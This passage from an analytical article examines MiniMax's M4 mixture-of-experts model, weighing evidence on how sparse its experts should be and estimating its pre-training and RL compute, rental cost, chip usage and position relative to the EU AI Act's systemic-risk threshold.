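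If only operations are counted, the formula predicts, in line with Apple's results, that the best model is the sparsest in the tested range, with 1.5% of its parameters active. The sparsest model is no longer best when chip time is counted. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. In another example, with 32 chips and five days to train a model, the best design had more than 1.5% of its parameters active, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest.

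Given 256 chips for 20 days, the program chose a model with 96 experts per layer and top-2 routing. It has 14.5 billion active parameters, 4.4% of the total, and the same expert sparsity as Kimi K2. A less sparse design with 32 experts would have done about 60% more useful arithmetic on the same chips, but its predicted loss was higher, so sparsity still helps on a cluster, up to a point.

The researchers then varied the time from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 chips. The best active share stayed between 3.7% and 8.5%, with no clear trend towards greater sparsity at larger budgets. Most of the models in the table fall inside that range, but M4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2 and Trinity Large are sparser. With 1,024 chips for 30 days, the best design had 58 billion active parameters, close to M4's 66 billion. An active share of 3.7% to 8.5% would put that design's total between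 0.7 and 1.6 trillion parameters, far below M4's 2.74 trillion.

That is only weak evidence that MiniMax made M4 too sparse, because the result is specific to one kind of hardware and software. The test machines connect eight chips with fast links, and spreading experts beyond a group of eight slowed training. Huawei and others now build much larger groups. The software was also fairly standard, and the best design for 256 chips used only 12.4% of their peak speed. Developers such as DeepSeek write their own software to keep chips computing while data moves between experts, which should make the best design sparser. MiniMax says in its launch post that it hit the power limits of several kinds of chip during most stages of M4's development. Chips that spend most of their time waiting for data seldom reach those limits, so MiniMax may have avoided much of the slowdown, though it doesn't give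 a utilization figure.

Sarkar and colleagues actually trained four of the designs that their program had ranked. Per operation, a model with 126 billion parameters led one with 250 billion for much of the run. Per unit of chip time, the larger model led, because its wider experts made it run about 1.2 times as efficiently. But the larger model was also slightly sparser, with 3.4% of its parameters active against 4.4%. The runs show that ranking designs by operations can mislead, which is the paper's main claim, but they don't directly show that 3.7% is about as sparse as a model should be.

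The paper supports MiniMax's choice of wide experts. Narrower experts lowered the predicted loss but slowed the cluster, by up to 2.66 times at 512 chips. The paper describes expert width with a ratio, 2.5 times the hidden width divided by the width of one expert, so a higher ratio means narrower experts. The program selected a ratio of 4 for most budgets and 2 for the largest cluster. M4's ratio is 3.5 if its experts are 5,120 wide, and Kimi K2's is almost 9. In the actual runs, the benefit of narrower experts had disappeared by a ratio of 8. MiniMax's wide experts may have lowered M4's quality only slightly or not at all.

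### From small models to 2.74 trillion parameters

M4 has about 320 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study of repeated data, and 35 times as many as the largest behind the Amazon formula. Carrying a result that far is risky, but the formula at least allows a rough estimate of what M4's extra experts are worth:

$$L = e + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c\,p^{-\lambda} + j\,p^{-\delta}\,N^{-\gamma}\,G^{-\eta}$$

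Here *N* is the total number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *p* is the share of parameters that are active (0.024 for M4) and *G* is the ratio that describes expert width. The other letters are constants that Sarkar and colleagues fitted to their runs. The term with *a* falls as the model gets bigger, and the terms with *c* and *j* rise as it gets sparser.

Suppose MiniMax had kept 66 billion active parameters and the same training data, and had changed only the number of experts. With the published constants, the formula gives:

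| Routed experts per MoE layer | Total parameters (billions) | Active share | Predicted loss, compared with M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 940 | 7.0% | 0.009 higher |
| 384 (M4) | 2,740 | 2.4% | – |
| 768 | 5,450 | 1.2% | 0.001 higher |

Going from 128 experts to 384 lowers the loss by 0.050 through greater size but raises it by 0.041 through greater sparsity, leaving a small but not trivial net reduction of 0.009. To match that reduction, the 128-expert model would need about 30% more tokens if the original run used 10 trillion, and about 50% more if it used 100 trillion. Extending Moonshot's trend for Kimi K2 to M4's sparsity gives a similar estimate of about 44% more compute.

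The two sources disagree about going further, to 768 experts. Moonshot's trend predicts another sizeable saving, while the Amazon formula predicts none and puts M4 close to the best number of experts for its active size. Neither prediction is reliable. Moonshot tested no expert sparsity above 64, and 768 experts would also take M4 outside the range of sparsity that Sarkar and colleagues tested for the Amazon formula. The formula was also off by about 0.008 on runs they had held back to check it, nearly as much as the predicted gain from 128 experts to 384.

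The evidence that sparsity helps is much stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Groups at Apple, Ant Group, Moonshot and Amazon used different data and different software, and all found that more experts lower the loss for the same number of operations. It would be surprising if this didn't hold at all for M4. M4 is probably better than a 940-billion-parameter version with the same training would have been, especially in factual knowledge. The small experiments can't show whether M4 is better than a version with an expert sparsity of 48 or 64.

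They also don't account for the extra chips needed to run the larger model. At 8 bits per parameter, the 940-billion-parameter version would fit on seven Ascend 950DTs, while M4 needs 20. A developer that cared only about training would choose the model with the lower loss. For one that has to serve the model for a year or more, the better choice depends on whether it has enough users to keep the 20 chips busy.

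### Why benchmark scores don't settle it

The small experiments are probably a better guide to the effect of sparsity than comparisons of finished models. For instance, M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are tied on Artificial Analysis's index, although K3.1 Pro comes from a design that uses 58% more parameters per token. That tie may not be evidence for M4's sparsity.

But almost everything else differs too. MiniMax and Moonshot trained on different data, for different lengths of time, with different attention designs. Training after the main stage also differed. According to MiniMax's launch post, M4's reinforcement learning used the equivalent of 20% of its pre-training compute, and the company trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. That work could easily account for a few points on a programming benchmark. Some of the published comparisons also use unequal test conditions, as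 Park's *MiniMax M4 출시* points out.

The same problem affects comparisons within one company. MiniMax's Text-01 and M1 have identical layouts, so sparsity explains none of the difference between them. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash caught up with V4-Pro at the same expert sparsity, partly because of better data. Between M3 and M4, MiniMax changed the number of experts, their width, the attention design and the computation per token at once.

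A clean test of whether sparser is better would need at least two models with the same active parameters, data and post-training but different numbers of experts. MiniMax ran a similar test of expert width for M2, at 17.8 billion parameters. Publishing M4's weights won't make such a test of sparsity possible. Outsiders will be able to make M4 use two or eight experts per token, but its router and experts were trained with four, so a drop in quality would mostly reflect the mismatch with training.

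## What M4 cost to train, compared with other models

M4's pre-training probably took between 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). Renting the chips for that much work would cost roughly $19 million to $64 million. The range is wide because the number of tokens in M4's training data is unconfirmed.

### Six operations per active parameter

The standard estimate of training compute is

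$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D,$$

where *N*<sub>active</sub> is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition for each active parameter when the model processes a token. Training then works backwards through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the incoming numbers and how it depends on the parameters. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, which adds the other four operations. With 66 billion active parameters, every trillion tokens costs M4 about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

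The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in attention. For M4, the dimensions that Park gives are enough to estimate it. In each layer, 128 heads compare a query of 256 numbers with up to 2,048 stored vectors, then blend the 192 numbers that each vector supplies as its value:

$$128 \times 2{,}048 \times (256 + 192) \times 2 \approx 235\ \text{million operations.}$$

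Over 68 layers, that is 16 billion operations per token in the forward pass, or 12% on top of the 132 billion for the parameters. The indexer adds almost nothing for short texts. For the last token of a million-token text, it checks about 250,000 keys in every layer, which adds another 70 billion operations and brings the omitted operations to 65% of the 132 billion. Developers usually do most of their pre-training on much shorter texts, so the true figure for M4 is probably closer to 12%.

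Limited chip memory can also raise the actual number of operations. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight. Estimates conventionally leave out the extra two. According to Park, many of the accelerators available to MiniMax have little HBM, so the company may well have used this method.

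The formula also describes a single successful run. Failed runs, small test models and data preparation all come on top.

### Choosing a range for the tokens

The low end of the range assumes 30 trillion tokens. MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. MiniMax is unlikely to have trained a much larger model on less data than M2.

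The high end assumes 100 trillion because MiniMax said in its M3 launch post that it could scale its data to that order of magnitude. That statement was about its data pipeline, and MiniMax may have used far less for M4.

The lower half of the range seems more likely. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were all trained on 400 to 700 tokens per active parameter. The same ratios would give M4 between 26 and 44 trillion tokens. M2 was trained on almost 3,000 per active parameter, but it is a small model that MiniMax designed to be cheap to run, and a developer can afford to train a small model for longer.

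| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 9.8 | 29.2 | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| MiniMax M4, low | 66 | 30 (assumed) | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Kimi K3, low | 104.2 | 30 (assumed) | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
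| MiniMax M4, high | 66 | 100 (assumed) | 4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Kimi K3, high | 104.2 | 100 (assumed) | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The compute figures are calculations with the same formula, and the token counts without a note are the developers' own.

M4 took between 7 and 23 times as much pre-training compute as M2. It probably also took more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though only about 20% more if M4 was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 uses 58% more compute per token than M4, so M4 would have taken less compute overall unless Moonshot trained K3 on much less data.

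The leading US developers don't publish token counts for their best models. However, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

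M4's training compute is also below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even at the high end of the estimate and with reinforcement learning included. MiniMax would have needed about 210 trillion tokens to reach that level. But Kaplan gives only an upper limit, so a Claude model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have used two to six times as much compute as M4, while one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> might have used less.

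The Huxiu review of M4 takes Kaplan's statement as encouraging for Chinese developers, since it suggests that a shortage of chips need not keep them from the frontier. That is reasonable for the final training run, but a company with more chips can still run more experiments beforehand, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Reinforcement learning: a fifth as much again

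In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training software makes the choices that led to success more likely. MiniMax says in its launch post that M4's RL took the equivalent of 20% of its pre-training compute. That is between 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and even the low estimate is more than M2's entire pre-training took. Pre-training and RL together took between 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

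Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If MiniMax trained once on every token that M4 wrote in practice attempts, the low estimate would be enough compute for about 4.5 trillion tokens.

The attempts can be very long. 凤凰网科技 describes a demonstration in which M4 worked for 24 hours and made more than 4,000 tool calls to build a web browser of about 120,000 lines of code from an empty folder. If a training task runs anywhere near that long, a crash partway through wastes a lot of computation. MiniMax says it therefore built its system so that a single failure, in a chip or in one of up to a million sandboxes, no longer interrupts training.

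MiniMax coordinates all this with software called Forge. The first version, which MiniMax described when it released M2.5, could train a model inside almost any agent program, including ones whose internal workings are hidden from the training system. The version used for M4, described in MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), had to handle about 3 trillion parameters, a million-token context and clusters on the scale of 10,000 accelerators.

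MiniMax's specialist models for 28 domains all started from the same model. Each could have its own tasks, rewards and cluster of chips, according to *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, Leiphone's article on M4's technical report. This suits a company with several kinds of chip, because the specialists can train in parallel without exchanging data at every step.

MiniMax merged the specialists using a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, as the student, generates its own attempt at a task. The specialist for that subject scores each token by how likely it would have been to generate it, and the student learns from those scores. The specialist doesn't have to run the tools again or generate tokens one at a time, which is slow.

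MiniMax reduced the compute further by training the student first on the opening part of each attempt, then on longer stretches once it stopped improving. In tests on three agent benchmarks, this took about 40% of the GPU-hours that training on complete attempts did. The student came close to the specialists' scores or slightly exceeded them.

Two other problems that 雷峰网 describes come directly from trying to save compute. One is the low precision of the 4-bit numbers MiniMax used in RL, where updates are so small that rounding can erase them. Suppose a weight of 1.10 lies between two permitted values, 1.0 and 1.5. Ordinary rounding gives 1.0 both before and after an update moves the weight to 1.11. In such cases, MiniMax rounds randomly, so that 1.10 rounds up 20% of the time and 1.11 rounds up 22% of the time. Over many weights, the small changes then show up in the 4-bit model. MiniMax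 found that starting from high-precision copies of the weights also helps preserve these changes.

The other problem is that attempts keep getting longer. Penalizing only reasoning tokens can backfire, because the model may think less at each step and then make more tool calls and corrections. MiniMax penalized both the tokens and the number of steps, which cut total output on the DeepSWE programming tasks by about 20%. M4 is still wordy compared with similar models.

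The Huxiu review says that RL was still producing gains at M4's scale and that MiniMax wants to raise RL's share of compute to 50%. ITBear's *MiniMax复盘M4进展 强化学习算力占比拟提至50%* (2026) gives the same figure. It isn't clear what the 50% is a share of. If it means half of pre-training compute, a model with M4's low estimate for pre-training would need 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in all. If it means half of all training compute, RL would use as much as pre-training and the total would be 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

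### Chip-hours and dollars

The best-known price for a large training run is DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, from December 2024. It is a useful starting point for M4 because DeepSeek showed how it got there. V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
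| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

This figure is the cost of renting the hardware to repeat V3's final training run, with the method already worked out. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said in the same report, earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. Many people still took it as the cost of developing V3.

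V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so each chip did 343 trillion useful operations per second on average. That is 35% of an H800's peak speed at 16 bits. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.) If MiniMax had trained M4 on H800s at the same rate with 30 trillion tokens, the run would have taken

$$\frac{1.19 \times 10^{25}}{343 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600} \approx 9.6\ \text{million chip-hours.}$$

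At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $19 million. It would take 40 days on 10,000 chips. Training on 100 trillion tokens would take 32 million chip-hours, which is $64 million and 134 days at the same price and number of chips.

Newer chips do more per hour but cost more to rent. The next table shows the cost of the 30-trillion-token run on Nvidia's GB300 at two levels of utilization, the share of the chip's peak 8-bit speed that goes into useful work. It uses a rental price of $5 per hour, from SemiAnalysis.

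| Chip | Utilization | Chip-hours (millions) | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 35% of 16-bit peak | 9.6 | $2 | $19 million |
| GB300 | 20% of 8-bit peak | 3.3 | $5 | $17 million |
| GB300 | 10% of 8-bit peak | 6.6 | $5 | $33 million |

Utilization affects training cost as much as the choice of chip does. M4 is much sparser than V3, which tends to lower utilization, though its wide experts should help. MSA2 speeds up the attention part of training. In MiniMax's tests at 16-bit precision, according to Park, the new attention kernel did 3.98 times as many operations per second as the old one in the forward pass, but only 1.54 times as many in the backward pass. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much work, the overall speedup for attention is closer to twofold than fourfold.

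Adding RL at the same price per operation brings the total to between $23 million and $77 million. This may be too low, because chips generating text often spend most of their time reading memory, so RL can take up a larger share of chip time than of operations. For M1's RL, MiniMax rented 512 H800s for three weeks at a cost of $534,700. By this estimate, M4's RL cost between 7 and 24 times as much.

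According to MiniMax's launch post, RL and evaluation take up 30–40% of all research and development compute, which leaves 60–70% for everything else, including M4's pre-training. If that split applies to M4, a rough lower limit for the whole project is 1.4 to 1.7 times the compute used for pre-training. That would cost at least $27 million with 30 trillion tokens and $92 million with 100 trillion. This minimum assumes that MiniMax ran no pre-training experiments and had no failed runs, so the real figure must be higher.

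In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, MiniMax reported research and development costs of $189 million for 2024 and $180 million for the first nine months of 2025. These figures include staff as well as computing, and cover video, speech and music models as well as language models, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of M4. They suggest, however, that the final training run was a modest part of the total cost of developing the model. According to a headline listed by 财新网, the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $117 million.

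### The dense model that nobody would train

Training a dense model with 2.74 trillion parameters on M4's data would take about 42 times as much compute. With 30 trillion tokens, that is 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about $800 million at the H800 price. This is over $700 million more than the cost for M4, but sparsity didn't necessarily save MiniMax that much.

But the dense model would almost certainly perform better, because it would use so much more computation on each token. Not all of the difference in training cost is therefore a saving.

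It also assumes that a developer with a fixed budget would choose such a model. A common rule of thumb for dense models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, MiniMax could have used the same money to train a dense model with about 315 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens, based on the 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in M4's low estimate.

In Ant Group's pilot experiment, a dense model needed a little over seven times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters. If the same ratio held for M4, a dense model of equal quality would need about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and sparsity would have saved MiniMax around $120 million. The ratio could be quite different at M4's size and sparsity, but it still gives a far better idea of the saving than 42, the ratio of M4's total parameters to its active ones.

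### Which chips trained M4

Press reports differ on how MiniMax used Chinese chips for M4. 第一财经's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026) says the company made full use of them to train a model of this size, including Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. 财新网 describes the work on Chinese chips as inference deployment and optimization, which means running the finished model.

MiniMax's launch post fits 财新网's version better. The company names the two Chinese chips in a passage about reducing the memory M4 needs to generate text, and its performance figures for the 950DT are for serving. In the passage on training, it says only that it pushed several chip platforms to their power limits during pre-training, RL and inference, without specifying which chips it used for pre-training.

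The dates also make the 950DT an unlikely choice for pre-training. Huawei planned to release the chip in the last quarter of 2026, and M4 had reportedly finished pre-training by early October. MiniMax could have had early samples, but it is very unlikely to have had enough for a run of 10 million chip-hours or more.

RL is harder to classify because part of it resembles serving. The model has to generate a huge number of attempts before the system can update its parameters, so chips that are good at generating text can do the first job while other chips do the second. Right after giving its figures for the 950DT, MiniMax says that M4's throughput advantage lets it carry out RL "at massive scale and low cost". The most likely reading is that Chinese chips generated at least some of the attempts, and other chips may have done the parameter updates.

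| Stage | What MiniMax has said about the chips |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Several platforms, not named |
| RL, generating attempts | Several platforms; the 950DT's throughput helps |
| RL, updating parameters | Several platforms, not named |
| Serving customers | Chinese chips, including the 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 |

Chinese chips can do at least some of the training for a model of this size. A group that includes Huawei says it post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Updating every parameter requires the same backward pass and the same traffic between chips as pre-training. But post-training takes far fewer operations, and Tom's Hardware notes that training is the part of AI development Chinese companies have found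 hardest to move off Nvidia hardware. Even at the low estimate, M4's pre-training would take more than a year on 1,000 chips that each matched an H800.

### The EU's threshold

Training M4 almost certainly took enough compute to bring it under the European Union AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk. M4 would reach that threshold at about 25 trillion pre-training tokens. The Act also counts other computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If RL added 20% to the pre-training compute, M4 would reach the threshold at 21 trillion tokens, well below what MiniMax used for M2.

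If MiniMax offers M4 in the EU, it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless the Commission agrees, the company must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce any systemic risks
- report serious incidents
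- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties come on top of those that apply to all general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Releasing the weights wouldn't exempt MiniMax from them, because the Act relaxes some documentation rules for open-source models but not for those with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

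The threshold is set in operations, so a sparse model can be very large without reaching it. A dense model with 2.74 trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 600 billion tokens, a fortieth of what M4 needs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was 3% below the threshold at the end of pre-training, so a small amount of post-training could have taken it over.
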